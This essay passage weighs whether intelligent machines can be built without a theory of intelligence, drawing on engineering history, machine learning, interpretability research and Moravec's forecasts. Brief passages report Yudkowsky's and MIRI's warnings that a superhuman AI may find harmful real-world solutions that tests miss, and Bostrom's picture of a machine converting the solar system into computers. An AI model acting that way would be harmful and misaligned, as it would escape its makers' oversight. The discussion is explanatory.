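In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built a steam engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston into the partial vacuum. Experimenters had shown in the previous century that the atmosphere could do this. Newcomen therefore knew the method and much of the mechanism, but nobody had a theory of heat engines until Sadi Carnot began one in 1824, and thermodynamics took shape only around 1850.

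In the meantime John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design by changing one part of a test engine at a time. James Watt noticed that the engine wasted steam by reheating its cylinder at every stroke, and he moved the condensing to a separate vessel. But neither could calculate how much improvement was still possible. According to the theory that grew out of Carnot's work, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

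1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, that is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. Newcomen's engine managed roughly half of one per cent. An engineer who knows the formula can see how much room is left, and that hotter steam will make more. Moravec could have used something like it for intelligence, since he had no way to measure how far the programs of his day were from their goal.

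Plant and animal breeders knew much less than Newcomen. Farmers in Mexico began turning a wild grass with a few hard seeds into maize about nine thousand years ago, but Gregor Mendel did not publish his experiments on heredity until 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900. Breeders knew only to keep the best plants and animals and breed from them. Their ideas about the mechanism were often wrong. In the nineteenth century, many bred good horses while believing that a mare's first mate could affect foals she later had by other stallions.

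Breeding is the best precedent for premise 3, the claim that engineers can build intelligence without a theory of it. Its large flaw is that a breeder starts with a living thing that already grows, feeds itself and reproduces, while researchers in the 1950s had no slightly intelligent machine to breed from. The precedent becomes much stronger once somebody has such a machine. Knowing some genetics also helped breeders a great deal. American maize yields stayed near 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the 1930s, then rose more than sixfold after farmers adopted hybrids that geneticists had developed, although fertilizer and machinery also contributed to the increase.

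The Wright brothers are a worse precedent for building without understanding than people tend to assume. Their glider of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Instead of building more gliders and hoping, they went home to Ohio, made a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and a fan, and measured the forces on small model wings of many shapes. They used the formula

lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × *C*

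where *C* depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and *k* is a constant for the pressure of moving air. The accepted value of *k*, which engineers credited to the same John Smeaton, was 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The Wrights found that it should be about 0.0033.

With 510 square feet of wing, a speed of 30 miles an hour and a *C* of 0.5, the corrected formula gives about 760 pounds of lift, which is close to the weight of the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane with a pilot aboard. The old constant gives almost 1,150 pounds. Anyone who trusted it would have built a machine that was too small or too heavy.

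The Wrights could work out in advance roughly how much their wings would lift, much as an engineer can for a bridge. They knew about method and mechanism, and they had measured laws from which they could derive a design. They could not explain why a curved wing produces lift. Mathematicians were only beginning to explain it, and they had no practical theory of wings until about 1918. Moravec's shingle with a strong engine would get off the ground without any of this knowledge, but the people who actually flew had measured a great deal first.

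None of these builders waited for a complete theory, so one is not always necessary. But they are a biased sample, because people remember the crafts that worked. Alchemists also had many methods and no theory, and they failed to turn lead into gold.

### Why building can be easier than explaining

In *Vehicles* (1984), Valentino Braitenberg used imaginary toys to explain his rule, which Moravec relied on. One toy is a cart with two light sensors at the front and two motors, each driving one rear wheel. Each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, and more light makes that motor run faster. If a lamp is on the left, the left wheel speeds up and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. A second cart has its wires crossed, so it turns towards the lamp, speeds up and hits it. Someone who watched the two carts without seeing the wiring might call one timid and the other aggressive,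 and might imagine a complicated mechanism to explain the difference.

The designer only has to follow the consequences of wiring he already knows, while the observer has to search through all the mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour, and tends to pick one that is too elaborate. Turing's sixteen-figure program is an extreme case, since it was quick to write but practically impossible to work out from its answers.

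Builders of intelligent machines, though, have set themselves a different task from the two Braitenberg compared. A designer who is happy with whatever a cart does can easily build one that does something interesting, but building one that does a particular difficult thing, such as translating French, is much harder. His rule gives good reason to expect that builders who succeed will often be unable to explain their machines, but no reason to expect success.

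W. Daniel Hillis was closer to the practical problem, because he designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors working at once. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, Hillis (1988) asked whether intelligence might be *emergent*, meaning a behaviour of a whole system that isn't obvious from the rules its many simple parts follow. Snowflakes, for example, emerge from the forces between water molecules. If intelligence emerged from neurons in the same way, someone might build a thinking machine just by connecting enough artificial ones. Hillis called this idea "seductive", because it would allow people to build intelligence without understanding it. He rejected it as a plan, because the word "emergence" doesn't specify what to connect to what.

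But he also thought that "even a little understanding could go a long way", and gave two examples from his own field. Engineers who design boats need to know how water swirls past an obstacle. The equations for this are about a century old, but nobody can solve them except in a few simple cases. Programmers can instead use a parallel computer to simulate billions of identical particles that move at a single speed along a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules behave nothing like this, yet the simulation produces realistic whirlpools and turbulence.

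Hillis acknowledged that physicists who knew a lot about fluids had built the model, but their knowledge mattered even more than he suggested. On a square grid, the simulated fluid flows differently along the grid lines than across them. Physicists used a symmetry argument to find that a hexagonal grid fixes this. Without that small piece of theory, someone could have spent years adding particles to the square grid, and more computing power would not have solved the problem.

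Hillis's other example, in which he evolved programs that sort lists of numbers, is closer to building without understanding. Each program was a pattern of comparisons and exchanges, and its chance of surviving depended on how accurately and efficiently it sorted. New programs combined the survivors' patterns, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, the population of hundreds of thousands included very efficient sorting programs, but Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked. He added that if the simulation had failed, he "would have had very little idea about how to fix it".

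That admission matters because a searcher can do without knowing the mechanism while the search is going well, but has nothing to go on when it stalls. Sorting is also unusually easy to score, and Hillis had no comparable test for intelligence. A computer can check whether a list is in order without being able to sort it, and can give partial credit when the list is only partly in order.

Danny Hillis tried to work out what a builder would need to know before starting. From experiments on memory, he estimated that a person's acquired knowledge amounts to about a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred, and that a machine would need to read its memory at about 100 billion bits a second. The Connection Machine could already do that. He guessed that an emergent system would not be intelligent by itself but would be something like an ape's brain, in which intelligence could grow once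 people had taught it what they know. He expected the teaching to be as uncertain as raising a child. Nearly forty years earlier, Turing had also estimated a billion digits of storage and proposed teaching a machine like a child.

David Waltz, who worked with Hillis at the company that made the Connection Machine, wanted more theory than this. In the same issue of Daedalus, he listed three obstacles to truly intelligent machines: the lack of a science of cognition, the software, and the hardware. He thought the hardware would probably be the easiest. But he doubted that people could write the software by hand, because the best programming teams have about five people and the job was far too big for five. The machine would therefore have to learn much of its own structure, and his science of cognition would largely aim to find out what to build in to make that learning possible.

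### The case that theory must come first

The physicist David Deutsch, who called machine intelligence inevitable but very hard, argued that the theory must come first. In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he wrote that people who hope to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before they can explain how it would work are like people who expect skyscrapers "to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". In a related 2012 article on the Oxford Martin School's website, he claimed that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. According to io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, he thought researchers would have to listen to philosophers to make the breakthrough.

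Deutsch had no doubt that AGI was possible, because he held that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, brains included. He thought the difficulty was in specifying the program. A programmer who writes a program to convert temperatures can say exactly which outputs would be correct and then check for them. But an AGI has to create new explanations. If a programmer lists the acceptable explanations of dark matter, the programmer has already thought of them, so a program that prints one has created nothing new. Deutsch concluded that what distinguishes human brains can't be specified like other features of a program, and that programmers therefore need a theory of how people create explanations.

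People can often recognize a right answer to an unsolved problem, even though nobody can list the right answers in advance. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no one has thought of, and an experiment can count against a theory that the experimenter never imagined. Minsky pointed out in 1961 that a search needs only a test of this kind. Good explanations are much harder to test than proofs, and Deutsch would have a better case if he argued that instead.

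The skyscraper comparison is a good objection to the idea that raw computing power is enough, because making a building taller will never make it fly. McCarthy had made nearly the same complaint about Moravec's billionfold faster computers. The comparison is a weaker objection to trial and error. A builder who varies everything and keeps whatever glides a little further might produce something that flies, which is more or less how birds evolved.

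Deutsch also protected his view from most of the evidence that could count against it. In the talk summarized by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If so, a program can get better at any number of things without weakening his view. In a comment on *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader quoted his claim that the field had made no progress in six decades and objected that programs which reason with probabilities were an important advance. Deutsch could have replied that they were an advance in AI, not AGI.

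In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" by about 2045, when machines far more intelligent than people would transform the world. They argued that faster hardware is not enough, and that the software would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate, but they thought a "complexity brake" would slow it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quoted their view that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

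They were less strict than this suggests. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they allowed three routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three would take longer than Kurzweil supposed, but accepted that a singularity "might one day occur", in a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*. Their article is therefore mainly about timing, and someone could accept all of it and still believe that persistence will eventually succeed.

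Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they feared because it must fit in the genome, which also counts against Putnam's "astronomical" tinkering. Much of the genome is repetition, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, half of them describing the brain. That is less than many commercial programs take up. Describing the wiring of an adult brain would take far more data, but that wiring develops from the genome's short instructions through growth and experience.

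Kurzweil was right that the genome's recipe for a brain is short, but a short recipe can be very hard to find or understand. Nobody can predict a brain's behaviour from its genome, which works only inside a living cell that already contains the machinery to use it. He was also arguing mostly about how soon scientists would understand the brain, so he and Allen disagreed less about the need for understanding than their quarrel suggests.

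Cannon (2011) rejected that shared assumption in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered this in their article by arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. They were right, but the missing knowledge, as with Minsky's artificial brain, is about the parts and need not amount to a theory of thought.

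Kassan pointed out in 2006 that biologists had studied the nematode *C. elegans* for about forty years and had mapped its roughly 300 neurons and 7,000 synapses, yet nobody had produced a computer model of its nervous system. This is good evidence that copying a nervous system requires much more than a wiring diagram. Even with unlimited computing power, he wrote, "we wouldn't know what to do with it". He also thought that brain science was going backwards, because the estimated number of neurons in the brain had risen in thirty years from between three and ten billion to a hundred billion, but that change is good evidence only of better counting.

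Kassan's arithmetic on software is worse, because it assumes one line of code for every synapse. The human cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses, so the program would be 25 million times as long as Windows and, at the usual rate of mistakes, would contain about 20 trillion errors. He noticed that the program might be short and most of the complexity might be in the data, but he called the distinction "unimportant". It is important because a short program can process a lot of data. One routine can display a photograph with ten million dots, for example. Similarly, one rule could apply to every synapse, with different numbers each time, and programmers would have to debug only that rule.

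He made a stronger point when he wrote that a misbehaving neural network can't be repaired like ordinary software, because nobody can trace the fault. Hillis had found the same with his sorting programs. But breeders can't repair a bad-tempered dog's genes either, so they breed from a different dog. Similarly, someone who can't fix a machine may be able to train another one. This is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't require a theory.

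Kassan also compared AI with flight. He wrote that fifty years after 1903, people had jet aircraft, helicopters and airlines, while fifty years of AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures". But he measured flight from its first success and AI from its first attempt. George Cayley sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, and fifty years later nobody had made a powered flight.

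### Impossible or merely unwise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had a different objection to building without understanding. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he listed five popular plans: running neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, waiting for the internet to become intelligent, typing in a huge number of common-sense facts, copying a brain piece by piece, and evolving a mind on an enormous computer. He thought all five appealed to people because they seemed to make understanding unnecessary. He conceded that copying and evolution would "eventually work" with enough time and resources, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon.

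He therefore accepted premise 3 in principle but disputed that ignorance is ever an advantage. When an acquaintance told him that neural networks were wonderful because nobody knew how they solved problems, he answered that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." Its makers could not predict that it would do anything they wanted. He also argued that people mistake their own confusion for a property of the subject. Stars and chemistry once seemed impenetrable too, and work on them became much easier after scientists understood them.

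Robin Hanson replied that some systems are "just a mass of details", which people have to master one by one, and that the history of AI gave little reason to expect a run of great insights. Yudkowsky answered that whether short explanations of intelligence exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in time. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on finding such explanations. When MinibearRex reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong in 2012, a commenter wrote that "You can build things you don't understand" and that people routinely did so in machine learning.

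By 2025 Yudkowsky himself was saying that people could build machine intelligence without understanding intelligence. He and Nate Soares published a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page in the book's online supplement, AI had got a long way without much understanding of intelligence, and the idea that people must understand it to produce it "doesn't hold water". In 2008 he had stressed that working without insight is hard and tedious, but trained networks had since made it look much less hard, and he now stressed the danger.

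A machine built without a theory of intelligence may be dangerous however easy it is to build. *MIRI's Approach*, a statement from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, grants that people could probably have taken neural networks quite far without a formal understanding of probability. But it says testing isn't enough for a machine more intelligent than its makers, because the machine may find harmful solutions in the real world that never came up in the tests. To be confident that it won't, its makers would need to know how it searches for solutions and why it should find only acceptable ones. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, gives this as the main reason to care whether intelligence can be understood at all.

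An intelligent machine that nobody understood would prove Deutsch wrong and answer Kassan's complaint that nobody knew what to build. It would not reassure Yudkowsky, who warned against such a machine.

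## What machine learning shows about building without understanding

Almost all progress in AI since about 2012 has come from *trained networks*, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or more numbers that a computer adjusts automatically using data. Nobody derived them from a theory of intelligence, so they are the best test so far of the claim that engineers can build machine intelligence without one. Their makers know the training method in complete detail but surprisingly little about the mechanisms it produces.

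### How a trained network is made

The makers start with an *architecture*, a plan of simple units and the connections between them. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, described a typical unit, the artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds the results to get a sum *s*. It then squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

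output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Newer networks use slightly different formulas. The neurons sit in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, which all start as random numbers. Its makers know the architecture exactly because they wrote it, often in a few hundred lines of code. They know much less about why one architecture works better than another, and usually choose by testing variants.

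They also need an *objective*, a score for how wrong the network is. A language model predicts the next word of a text by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability. Its error, or *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 1 per cent gives 4.6. The makers know what they are scoring, but not what a network must be able to do to score well. A network that can multiply is more likely to continue the text "17 × 24 =" correctly, but the makers don't specify multiplication in the objective.

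Hillis had no test for intelligence that could guide a search. Next-word prediction comes close to being one, because a model can get partial credit for every word and existing text supplies the answers.

The data are mostly text from websites, books and computer code. The makers choose the sources and filter out some of the low-quality text, but none of them has read it all. Reading ten trillion words nonstop at 250 words a minute would take one person about 76,000 years.

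Then the training begins. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.2 and −0.4, and its output should be 1 because the picture shows a cat. The sum is 0, so the output is 0.5. If the error is half the square of the difference between output and target, calculus gives the slope of the error for each weight:

slope = (output − target) × output × (1 − output) × input

The slopes are −0.125 and −0.0625. Subtracting them from the weights gives 0.325 and −0.3375, and the same picture now produces an output of 0.54. This is one step of *gradient descent*. A computer repeats it for every weight in the network, on one batch of data after another, usually in much smaller steps.

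The network's makers know this procedure exactly, but they don't know what any particular adjustment is for. A weight goes up slightly because the increase would have made the network a little better at predicting the last batch of text. Usually nobody can tell whether the change improved the network's grammar or its knowledge of geography.

Minsky doubted that small improvements would make much progress on hard problems, but the obstacles he described have been less serious in very large networks than people expected. Engineers were relying on this before mathematicians had any explanation for it, and the explanations are still partial.

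In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared building a neural network to growing a plant in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but not where each leaf goes. The makers of a network choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from these. He called the makers' lack of understanding of how their networks work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but maize breeding is a precedent, since farmers began it about nine thousand years ago without understanding heredity.

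### Results without a theory

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day by running several proof-checking programs on it.

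Six months earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its language models had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time such a model had solved a fairly well-known problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, carried a million-dollar prize. Few experts expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050.

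Claude had human help with the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People may have been close to a proof without AI. Hours after the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which others are still checking.

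The proof is also a good example of success without understanding, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

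Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI had a theory of mathematical discovery from which to design these models. The companies trained networks on text, then on problems whose answers a computer could check. This is strong evidence against the view that people must explain an ability before they can build a machine that has it.

### Looking inside

Anthropic's researchers write on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, their website about how language models work, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The researchers have still learned a good deal. Most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each correspond to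 a single concept, or *feature*.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. One stood for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, the researchers had found about 3 per cent of them.

Researchers also traced some of the steps between features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin. In another experiment, they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does, since strengthening it would not have this effect if its label fit only by coincidence.

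Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers could use such methods to diagnose problems reliably in even very advanced models. Anthropic's team has since lowered its ambitions. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) said the team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the hurry is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

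Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the most famous case, an image network called InceptionV1. Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but calls this a working hypothesis.

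In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that single neurons in language models are also easier to describe than most researchers had thought. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarized some of their evidence: removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, and short descriptions of what a neuron does helped to predict when it would fire. The same writer pointed out that nobody outside the big companies knows whether this holds for those companies' models, because the architectures are secret.

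Such findings call for caution because methods of analysis can turn up convincing patterns that mean nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the standard statistics of the time let chance patterns through. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, noted that popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A description that predicts how a neuron will behave on new text is less likely to arise by chance, so Goodfire's tests are more convincing than a list of neurons with sensible names.

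Premise 3 holds whichever side is right, because the machines worked before anyone could explain them. If Cammarata is right, analyzing them is easier than Braitenberg's rule suggests. But even a complete catalogue of one network's neurons would only describe its mechanism, and would not by itself let an engineer calculate how to build a more intelligent network.

### The ideas that persistence needed

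Machine learning got to where it is through new ideas as well as persistence. According to Brooks, researchers have repeatedly taken up neural networks and abandoned them. Minsky had left them for other methods by 1956, most of the field followed after *Perceptrons* in 1969, and most left again about a decade after a revival in 1986. A few people kept working on them, and the others usually came back because of a new idea.

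The revival of 1986 came from *backpropagation*, a small piece of calculus that made the search practical. It calculates the slopes for every layer by working backwards from the error at the output. Without it, a builder could change one weight slightly, run the network again, and see how much the error changed. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so finding all the slopes this way would take 175 billion runs. Backpropagation finds them with roughly as much computation as two extra runs. Cleverer kinds of trial and error change many weights at once, so the real advantage is smaller, but still enormous.

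Another idea was the *transformer*, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. LSTMs, the leading language networks before it, read a text one word at a time and carried forward a fixed-size summary of what they had read. A transformer calculates for each word how relevant every earlier word is, and draws directly on the relevant ones. It can also process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

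The most recent big step was reinforcement learning on reasoning, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A network writes out many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, so the method could not work until networks could already solve some of the problems.

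How much progress came from ideas like these, and how much from bigger computers? Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000, while the computing that people used grew about ten-million-fold. These gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

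4.3 / (4.3 + 7) = 38 per cent from algorithms

Another researcher has argued that the estimate for algorithms is about ten times too high, which would reduce their share to roughly a third.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000 came from. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than ten. The big gains came from two changes whose value grows with the size of the computer. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the computers of 2023, the gap was 352-fold.

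The other change was a correction to a *scaling law*. Researchers had found that as they add computing power, the loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve:

loss = *L* + *a* / *Cᵇ*

Here *C* is the amount of computing, *a* and *b* are constants measured by experiment, and *L* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never completely predictable. With this formula, a company can train a few small networks and estimate how well a big one will predict text before paying for it. This is a partial theory of trained networks. Engineers derive designs from it, but they can't use it to predict the loss at which a network will be able to prove theorems.

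The first well-known version, from 2020, also recommended putting too much of any extra computing into bigger networks and too little into more data, partly because it was based only on experiments with small networks. A team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022, much as the Wright brothers had corrected the accepted constant for air pressure. Gundlach and colleagues put the correction at a factor of 3.7 by 2023, assuming builders had followed the old advice.

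In all, they could explain a factor of 3,360. The transformer and the corrected scaling law accounted for 88 per cent of this, measured in logarithms, and a factor of six or seven remains unexplained. Their largest network had only 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation.

If the figures are roughly right, they support Moravec more than they first seem to. The computing budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a factor of 352 takes a little over four years. Without the transformer, people who kept buying bigger computers might have reached the level of 2023 in about 2027. Lacking an idea therefore seems only to delay progress, at least while the money lasts. But the LSTM falls further behind the transformer as the computers grow, and it was itself an idea that someone had to find.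 The accounts also begin in 2012, so they leave out backpropagation, which no affordable amount of extra computing could have replaced.

### Moravec's forecasts and the record

Moravec predicted in 1998 that a $1,000 computer would perform 100 trillion operations a second before 2030, matching the whole-brain figure he had scaled up from the retina. By 2025 a graphics card with a list price of about $1,000 could do more than 100 trillion low-precision additions and multiplications a second. It reaches that speed only on highly repetitive work, which is the kind trained networks need. So Moravec's prediction about speed came true a few years before his deadline. He was much too optimistic about memory. He estimated that a brain stores 100 trillion bytes, and such a card holds about 16 billion, some 6,000 times less.

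Nobody trains a leading model on a $1,000 machine, though. At 100 trillion operations a second, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²² operations by the age of twenty. Training GPT-3 took about five times as many, yet the model was far less capable than an educated adult. If the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2020, those of 2026 took roughly 20,000 times as many operations as a brain would perform in its first twenty years.

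The difference has several possible explanations. The brain may do far more computation than Moravec thought, and Sandberg's estimate was a hundred times higher. Evolution may have done much of the learning before birth, or gradient descent may be inefficient. If either of the last two explanations is correct, McCarthy was right that computers as fast as a brain would still lack the right program, and Moravec was right that a large surplus of computing power could make up for a bad program.

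Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. He recalled that under his 1974 plan to link a million chips, "the growing computer would be a platform to evolve the algorithms". He later gave this up and waited for cheap computers and a robot industry. What happened was closer to the 1974 plan. Companies have linked more than a hundred thousand chips at a time, at a cost of billions, and used them to develop the algorithms.

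The robots Moravec predicted have done much worse. By 2018, when his timetable called for robots with the abilities of a mouse, Brooks counted more than 20 million robots in homes, but most of them vacuumed floors. Abstract reasoning, which Moravec had not expected until the 2030s, came early, before anyone had built a household robot with the dexterity of a monkey.

Moravec had already noticed why this might happen. In *Mind Children* he wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He thought evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was a recent trick. But he also believed that reasoning like ours had to rest on those older skills, so he put it last in his timetable. Language models instead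 reached reasoning through text. Robots probably lag behind partly because people have published trillions of words but very few records of what a hand feels when it picks up a cup.

Moravec expected machines to take over the design of their successors once they had caught up with people, but they have started sooner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave language models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for another model. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate AI program wrote the code. At least two of the 24 human experts also attempted each problem, with the same help. The models and the experts each had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

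The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert attempt on each problem, though with so few problems the true figure could be from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results only about every fifteen.

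Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having another model classify 540 of the solutions that the models submitted and about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. Most of the better solutions combined or modified published techniques, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't contain one either. In forty hours of computing, people and machines both did the kind of engineering that Moravec had recommended, and neither produced anything that McCarthy would have counted as the work of one of his Einsteins.

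### Are these machines intelligent?

Moravec and Minsky meant machines that do what people do by perceiving, planning and reasoning. People who think that such machines have arrived, or nearly arrived, can point to the Riemann hypothesis, which others chose as a test in advance. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that converts the solar system into computing equipment to prove the hypothesis. Williams reported that after the real proof, Yudkowsky called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Halpern's objection that the thought in such machines is "canned" human thought is also harder to defend when no human had thought of the proof.

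Williams also gives the sceptics' case that the ability to prove theorems may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so machines could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can check work in mathematics and programming, which makes training much easier. The sceptics' best evidence is that the models do worse where no such check exists.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The strongest model they reported, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers. Zhong, Xu and colleagues, in *IdeaTaste* (2026), had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and compared them with what people published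 in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did far worse on the concrete approaches. This second result is weaker evidence, because a proposal can be good without resembling later work.

Jaffe and Sherburn directly tested the effect of checking by hiding the scoring rule and practice scores from the models on four of their problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times, as would be expected if trial and search depend on a good test. But four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never had to work without the scores, so people might have done just as badly.

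Brooks argued in 2018 that AI programs seem to understand more than they do because people supply the meaning. Someone using a search engine chooses the words, judges the results and tries again when they are wrong. Alpöge similarly steered Claude towards a promising setting. Brooks also suspected that human-level AI would take "hundreds of years". That estimate already looks far too pessimistic for mathematics, though a proof is only weak evidence against his doubts about robots.

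Deutsch's standard is the hardest to apply. He wanted a machine that creates new explanations, and thought nobody could build one without a theory of how people do it. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If they find either in the proof's 17 million lines, and it came from Claude, a trained network has done what Deutsch said would require a theory. If they find only an assembly of known techniques, he can say it was a search. Mathematicians expect to spend months reading the proof before they can tell which it is.

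## Does enough effort guarantee success?

Trained networks have advanced machine intelligence far beyond what Minsky lived to see. But past progress can't by itself establish the persistence argument's conclusion that people who keep trying *will* succeed. Whether they will depends on how the chance of success changes as they keep trying.

### Adding up the yearly chances

Let *h*(*t*) be the chance that people succeed in year *t*, given that they have failed in every year before it. They then fail again in year *t* with probability 1 − *h*(*t*), so the chance that they never succeed is

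(1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × (1 − *h*(3)) × …

for as long as they keep trying. If every *h*(*t*) is below 1, this product shrinks to zero only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. The reason is that 1 − *h* is never larger than e⁻ʰ, so the whole product is never larger than e raised to minus the sum of the chances. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of failing forever vanishes. If the sum stays finite, the product stops at some number above zero, and people could try forever and still fail.

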